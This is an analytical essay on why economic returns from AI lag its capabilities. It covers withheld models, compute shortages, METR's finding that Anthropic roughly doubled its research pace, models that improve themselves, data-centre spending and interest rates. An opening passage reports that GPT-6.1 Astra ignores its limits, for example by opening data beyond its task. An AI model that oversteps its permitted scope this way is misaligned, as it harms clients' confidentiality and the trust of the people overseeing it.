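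Mythos Preview and Astra's cyber functions are examples of withheld capability, since many companies would presumably pay for them. GPT-6.1 Astra is a less clear case because it ignores its limits, and paid work requires an agent that stays within them. An accounting firm that asks an agent to check one client's books, for example, doesn't want it to open another client's. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model therefore isn't evidence that the company has a finished product waiting.

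Anthropic also has newer models than the ones it sells. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Some of the delay between training and release is ordinary testing.

We can roughly estimate how much revenue such delays could explain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew 4.5-fold in about eleven months, to $131 billion. If better models caused all of that growth, and every model reached customers six months late, releasing them at once would have multiplied revenue by about 2.3, to roughly $300 billion. This estimate is generous, because customers also take time to start using a new model. Even so, $300 billion is only 1.5% of the $20 trillion that remote workers earn. The cyber functions matter less, since they serve one line of work.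 If they could earn $10 billion a year, total revenue would rise by 8%.

Withheld models also can't explain why firms have gained so little from the models already on sale. About four-fifths of American firms weren't using AI, according to the Census Bureau, so a better model used only inside Anthropic makes no difference to them.

If withholding is an important cause of the missing returns, sales should jump when a developer lifts a restriction or releases a delayed model. But OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after it released GPT-6.2. One disappointing model doesn't settle whether withholding is important, but it shows that a newer model won't necessarily bring in more money.

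### Shortages of computing power

A developer can also lose sales because it has too few chips to run its models. The French technology site Clubic reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned capacity for tenfold growth in a year, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. At that rate, usage triples in three months, compared with an increase of about 1.8-fold at the planned rate. Usage was therefore about two-thirds higher than planned by the end of the quarter.

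That is good evidence of strain, but the 80-fold figure covers only the usage that Anthropic could supply. It excludes the sales Anthropic lost, and there seems to be no public estimate of those. Revenue growth also sped up while computing power was supposedly scarce. Todd estimates that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

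Prices are another clue to whether supply is limiting sales. A company that can't meet demand has little reason to offer discounts, yet by autumn both OpenAI and Anthropic had cut some prices. OpenAI's sales stalled that autumn mainly because customers disliked its new model, which more chips wouldn't have fixed.

AI companies could serve more customers if they did less research. In estimating AI output, Korinek and McKelvey assume that training uses half of all computing power. If OpenAI and Anthropic also sold that half at current prices, their revenue would double to about $260 billion. In practice, prices would fall, and the companies would have no new models to sell the following year.

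A shortage of computing capacity is easy to test for. If it is limiting sales, they should rise when a new data centre opens, even if the model stays the same.

### AI companies as users of their own models

If slow adoption is the main reason returns are small elsewhere, AI companies should already have large returns. Anthropic's employees, for example, get new models before anyone else and can use Claude without waiting for a contract or a security review. If AI companies' returns were also small, it would be hard to blame slow adoption.

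Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which may overstate AI's role. But overstatement could explain the whole rise only if it had grown much larger within those six months.

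The index doesn't measure how much AI sped up the research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August put that speed-up at less than twofold. This is compatible with the index, because under the weak-links formula with σ at 0.5, fully automating 26% of the work would raise output by 35%, or by 83% if everyone freed by the automation moved to the remaining work.

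Extrapolating the index is unreliable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The share will reach 51% in February 2027 if it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but about 92% if it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the last few per cent may be the hardest to automate.

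### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In this eleven-week study, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways to analyse the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were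 understated or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Infobae reports that Anthropic had published an acceleration estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. Outsiders who could test only public models would have seen less acceleration.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. But METR warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 1.3 times the one METR used for comparison, a 1.9-fold increase shrinks to about 1.5-fold.

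Anthropic's private estimates were closer to METR's than its public statement suggested. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version of Anthropic's August report was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

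The exact number matters for Anthropic's safety policy because the company plans stricter precautions once AI helps it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed this early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter for judging economic returns, since METR's plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3.

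In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal of evidence from METR's report on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are believable, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment for the work, and according to Mowshowitz its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that some METR staff still disagree about the size of the acceleration.

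### From a faster programmer to a faster company

The 12-fold gains that Anthropic employees reported in October were about double those they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of such surveys in a review of an earlier risk report, objecting to the small sample, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people had spent answering it.

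As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck in turning such gains into faster progress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the amount of code is still useful evidence of productivity. Anthropic claims that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they used to. In an essay giving his own view, Kwa (2026) argues from this claim that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output.

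Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and their other work is 0.5. If they divide their time to maximize total output, they will write eight times as much code only once coding is about 23 times as fast. Coding then takes 17% of their time, leaving 83% for other work, and their total output is about 2.7 times what it was.

The weak point is the assumption that each line of code is as valuable as before. A reply to Kwa's essay describes a team that now tests many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as it used to. Such a team could write eight times as much code and gain very little. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa.

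Estimates that don't depend on counting code are lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in spring 2026, guesses that AI made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and 1.6 times as fast a few months later. It attributes the increase to better models, better tools, and people learning what to use AI for. If so, even some of the keenest users were still adapting, which is modest evidence that returns lag behind capabilities.

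Technical workers in a wider survey by METR don't expect a sudden jump. The median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold by March 2025 and 2-fold by March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. On those figures, AI would add 25% to the value of their work in the year to March 2027, down from 54% the year before.

OpenAI's evidence is less encouraging than Anthropic's. The company said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had still needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

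### Could the acceleration feed itself?

If better AI speeds up AI research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the research again. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when this loop would sustain itself. They calculate the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities around it. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%.

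Suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 5% improvement. The strength of this feedback loop is 0.5, so the next improvements are 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, and the total approaches 20%. If the strength were above one, each improvement would be larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from existing data that the loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

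A doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't contradict this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and points out that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop has crossed it. A company with a weak loop can still progress quickly if it has good researchers and plenty of computing power. Or the loop may be strong enough, but the growth isn't visible yet because better AI takes a long time to speed up research.

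METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

### What Anthropic's gains imply for other firms

Doubling the pace of a company's research is a large gain by ordinary economic standards. By comparison, customer-support agents in the best-known workplace study became 15% more productive. If METR is roughly right, today's systems have no flaw serious enough to make them useless for real work.

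Other companies won't necessarily gain as much soon. AI research consists largely of programming and of experiments with measurable results, which suit AI well. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and McCandlish says it concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. An insurance company does less programming and experimentation, and more of its work is the kind AI does badly.

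Employees' estimates of their own gains doubled within months, when they got a better model. They were already enthusiastic users, so their use of AI can't have increased nearly as much. This suggests that the earlier models limited the gains of even the people with the fewest other obstacles. Ordinary firms may therefore need better models as well as more time.

If Anthropic had found no gain, nobody could have argued convincingly that an ordinary bank would benefit once it had finished its security reviews. A small gain, such as the lower end of METR's range, would be consistent with a lag, but after the lag firms could expect only a 30% improvement in their most suitable work, even with the best models and very willing staff.

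Anthropic profits from faster research only if the better models bring in more than they cost to develop. A rival that speeds up equally could force it to pass the benefit on to customers.

### Data centres as a forecast

Companies that build data centres are betting on future returns. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures cited by Tom's Hardware. Some of this is for ordinary cloud computing, but most of the growth is for AI.

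The spending gives a rough idea of how much revenue investors expect. If the equipment lasts five years and its owners want a return of 10% a year, $725 billion of equipment has to earn about $190 billion a year after electricity and staff costs. If the four companies spent the same amount every year, they would eventually need about $950 billion a year. That is far more than AI companies earn now, but less than 5% of the wages for remote work. Investors can therefore think these data centres are a good investment without expecting AI to replace most office workers.

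Investing in AI can make sense for a company even if it thinks the investment will probably fail. It might spend $100 billion for a 25% chance of owning something worth $500 billion. On average it comes out $25 billion ahead, although it has a 75% chance of losing the whole $100 billion. A company might also invest to protect a business it already has. If Google fears that chatbots will replace its search engine, building data centres can be sensible even if its total profit never rises.

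The telecoms boom of the late 1990s shows how badly such a forecast can go wrong. Telephone companies and new rivals borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. They justified the spending with a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, found that this had been true only in 1995 and 1996, and that traffic was doubling about once a year.

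Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows nearly 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold. Engineers were also learning to send much more data through each fibre. Most of the new cable sat unused when the boom ended, and Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002.

The fibre worked as promised, and people did eventually use the internet far more, but the companies that paid for the cables had expected demand much sooner. Later owners bought networks cheaply, and much of the benefit went to people who watched videos over them. Anyone who took the spending of 1999 as evidence that returns would come in 2001 would have been wrong.

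The comparison with fibre isn't exact, because AI companies' customers are already paying for much of the capacity. But the risk is greater in one respect, because unused fibre remains useful for decades, while an AI chip may be obsolete in five years. Investors who are right about AI but several years early could still lose most of their money.

### What interest rates would show

Interest rates can show what investors expect from the whole economy. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if markets expected transformative AI soon. They concluded from the low rates at the time that markets didn't expect it within about 30 years.

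Their reasoning starts from a standard formula:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If they were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

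The argument also covers AI that kills everyone. People who expect to die soon have no reason to save for old age, which again pushes rates up. So a high rate wouldn't show whether investors expected AI to go well or badly.

Investors who are unsure would raise rates much less. Imagine a bond that pays $100 in 30 years. If transformative AI has made its owner enormously rich by then, or has killed them, the $100 is worth almost nothing to them. If investors give one of these outcomes a probability of p, the bond's price should fall by about that fraction, and

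rise in the annual interest rate ≈ −ln(1 − p) / 30

A 20% probability would raise the rate by only about 0.7 percentage points, and a 50% probability by about 2.3 points. Real rates rose in the two years after the economists wrote. If AI explained all of a one-point rise, the implied probability would be 26%, but government borrowing and central banks' efforts to lower inflation can easily move rates by that much.

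One objection is that people who expect AI to take their jobs, or who think that only the owners of capital will do well after it arrives, might save more, which would lower interest rates. Another is that if most of the gains went to a few very rich people, everyone else's consumption might grow slowly, and the formula would predict a smaller rise in rates.

Another objection is that bond investors may be wrong about AI. Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who knows better can bet on higher rates and profit before AI arrives, as long as other investors change their minds by then. But if most investors changed their minds only a few months before transformative AI, someone who made the bet ten years early might run out of money or patience.

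Data-centre budgets can signal large returns from AI even when interest rates don't. AI that earned $1 trillion a year could pay for the data centres, but $1 trillion is less than 1% of world output and would hardly affect how much people save. Investors can therefore expect AI to be very profitable without expecting it to transform the economy.
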